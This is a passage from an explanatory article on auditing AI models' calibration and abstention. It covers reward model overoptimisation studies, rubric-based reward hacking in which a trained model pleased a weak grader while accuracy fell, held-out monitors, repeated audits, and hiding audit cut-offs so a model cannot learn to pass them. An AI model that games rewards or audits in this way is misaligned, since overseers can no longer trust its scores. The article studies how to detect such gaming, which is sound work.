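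With these payoffs, results would vary by roughly 1 point per decision. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 points would take about 1,600 decisions in each group, and more if each reader makes many decisions. A test of that size is practical for a final candidate but not for every version saved during training. Readers in an experiment also have little at stake, and they may check answers more or less carefully than they would at work.

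### Watching two scores during training

All of these checks compare finished versions. During training, a developer can watch for problems by tracking the score that training optimises alongside one it doesn't use. This approach follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements it needed. It called this model's score the "gold" reward. It then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies that imitated the gold model's preferences, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

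They described this fall with simple formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, so doubling *d* from its best value loses the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

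Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either a different kind of noise or another variant of Goodhart's law caused it. They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. In their experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Longer answers are a well-known shortcut to higher scores, but correcting for length didn't remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

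Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With *M* comparisons behind the proxy and a limit *K* on the KL divergence, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, the formula fitted the peak reward well for proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the peak by only about 40%, and that the limit on divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. None of these studies tested calibration or hallucination scores, but a developer with a few hundred graded questions has reason to optimise gently.

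In all of these experiments, the gold judge was itself a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a stronger reference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with one language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

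With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and computed the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

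Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A held-out judge who uses the same criteria as the training grader will therefore miss whatever the criteria leave out. At least one held-out measure should be of a different kind, such as accuracy when the model is forced to answer.

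The held-out judge needn't be perfect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger held-out judge, and argues that a fixed bias in either one can't widen the gap between their scores. This holds only if the bias stays constant during training. If the held-out judge favours short answers and training makes the answers longer, its scores will fall even if the answers are as good as before. A developer can test the monitoring by adding a known bias to the training judge and checking whether this triggers an alert. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this.

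If the developer uses the held-out score to choose a version, the final report needs another measure that played no part in the choice.

### Graders, composite scores and repeated audits

Every check except the last relies on a grader. Moon compared three automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 random replies. Two language models agreed with the labels 97.1% and 95.4% of the time, and a text-matching program agreed 83.8% of the time. Using the text-matching program changed the outcome of two of the study's main tests. The definition of a refusal also affected scores. Counting only replies that opened with an abstention phrase as refusals moved one model's score by 0.27.

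Small grading errors can outnumber the real changes in a transition table. If a grader is wrong 3% of the time, independently for each version, about 6% of the questions will seem to change category even if no response changed in quality. A claimed gain of two points then needs checking by hand, especially on the questions that changed category.

Composite scores can hide a trade-off. In Liu and colleagues' paired test, Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied with the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Claude completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. Someone who mainly wants tasks completed would prefer Gemini, and someone who is more worried about an unauthorised bank transfer would prefer Claude, so the report should give both rates.

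Private questions prevent a model from memorising answers, and fresh ones limit the damage when a private set leaks. Liu and colleagues built a pipeline that generates new paired tasks on demand, and three annotators each rated between 94% and 98% of a sample as well designed. Keeping questions private or fresh does not show whether a model refuses too often.

An audit can also become a target. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow stated thresholds, but it responded inconsistently to thresholds that weren't in its training. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop declining to answer. A version trained on four thresholds declined more as the threshold rose but still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because it often didn't follow the rule it was trained on. An audit that used only the training thresholds and wording could have passed a model that had learned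 little of the rule.

Repeated use makes an audit less reliable, even if no model is trained on it. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a team submits 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should limit how often it runs the full audit and report the number of attempts.

### What to disclose and what to conceal

Evaluators who use open rubrics tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, while researchers running psychiatric trials try to hide the entry cut-off from raters. The two practices are compatible because the penalty is part of the task and the cut-off is not. A model told that wrong answers carry a heavy penalty can decline doubtful questions, which is what the user wants. A developer who knows the test questions, or knows that a release requires fewer than 10% wrong answers, can improve the result without making the model more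 useful. Raters in these trials likewise learn exactly how to score each symptom but not what total a patient needs to enter the trial.

A developer can therefore decide what to disclose to a model by considering how it could best respond to the information. Information that would improve its behaviour on every question belongs in the prompt, but information that would only help it pass the audit should stay hidden until the audit is over.

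A model can learn a hidden cut-off by trial and error during training, so the cut-off has to be kept out of the reward as well as the prompt, and kept from the people tuning the model. Secrecy also lets an evaluator change the cut-off after seeing the results. To guard against this, the evaluator can give an outsider a hash of the cut-offs before the test, and later prove that the cut-offs didn't change. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and the code changes if anyone edits the text. Moon recorded a hash of the study's plan before the main run.

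### A report for a release decision

The table shows an audit of a hypothetical model on 1,000 factual questions. The model's developer wants to announce that wrong answers have fallen from 38% to 11%.

| Check | Old version | New version | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 62% / 38% / 0% | 53% / 11% / 36% | Fewer errors, but also fewer right answers |
| Penalised score, *t* = 0.75 | −0.52 | 0.20 | Beats declining everything, which scores 0 |
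| Newly declined questions | – | 255 were wrong, 105 were right | 71% avoided an error, against 38% at random |
| Other changes | – | 25 wrong to right, 10 right to wrong | Too few to claim new knowledge |
| Error rate at 64% coverage | 24% | 17% | Better at equal coverage |
| Declined at stated thresholds of 50% / 75% / 90% | 0% / 1% / 2% | 35% / 36% / 37% | Fails: barely responds to the penalty |
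| Forced accuracy on the 360 declined questions | 29% | 30% | No sign of lost knowledge |
| Accuracy on easier / harder half | 92% / 32% | 88% / 18% | Most lost answers were on hard questions |
| Paired items: answered correctly / declined correctly / both | 88% / 12% / 11% | 81% / 58% / 47% | Large gain, but misses many unanswerable questions |
| Readers' points per question | −0.10 | 0.27 | Better decisions; 95% interval for the gain 0.30 to 0.44 |
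| Held-out grader during training | – | Rose until step 600, then flat | Developer kept the step-600 version |
| Grader's agreement with 300 hand labels | 96% | 95% | Too small an error to explain the main changes |
| Full audits run | – | 2 | Little room for a lucky pass |

The improvement is real, and the new version suits general factual questions. With its default behaviour, it scores above zero at any threshold up to about 83%. At a 90% threshold, which might suit questions about drug doses, it would score −0.46, worse than declining every question, and stating the penalty in the prompt would hardly help. The developer should release it for general use but keep it out of the medical product unless an external confidence threshold passes the same audit on medical questions. The announcement should add that the model now declines 36% of questions and answers 53% correctly, down from 62%.
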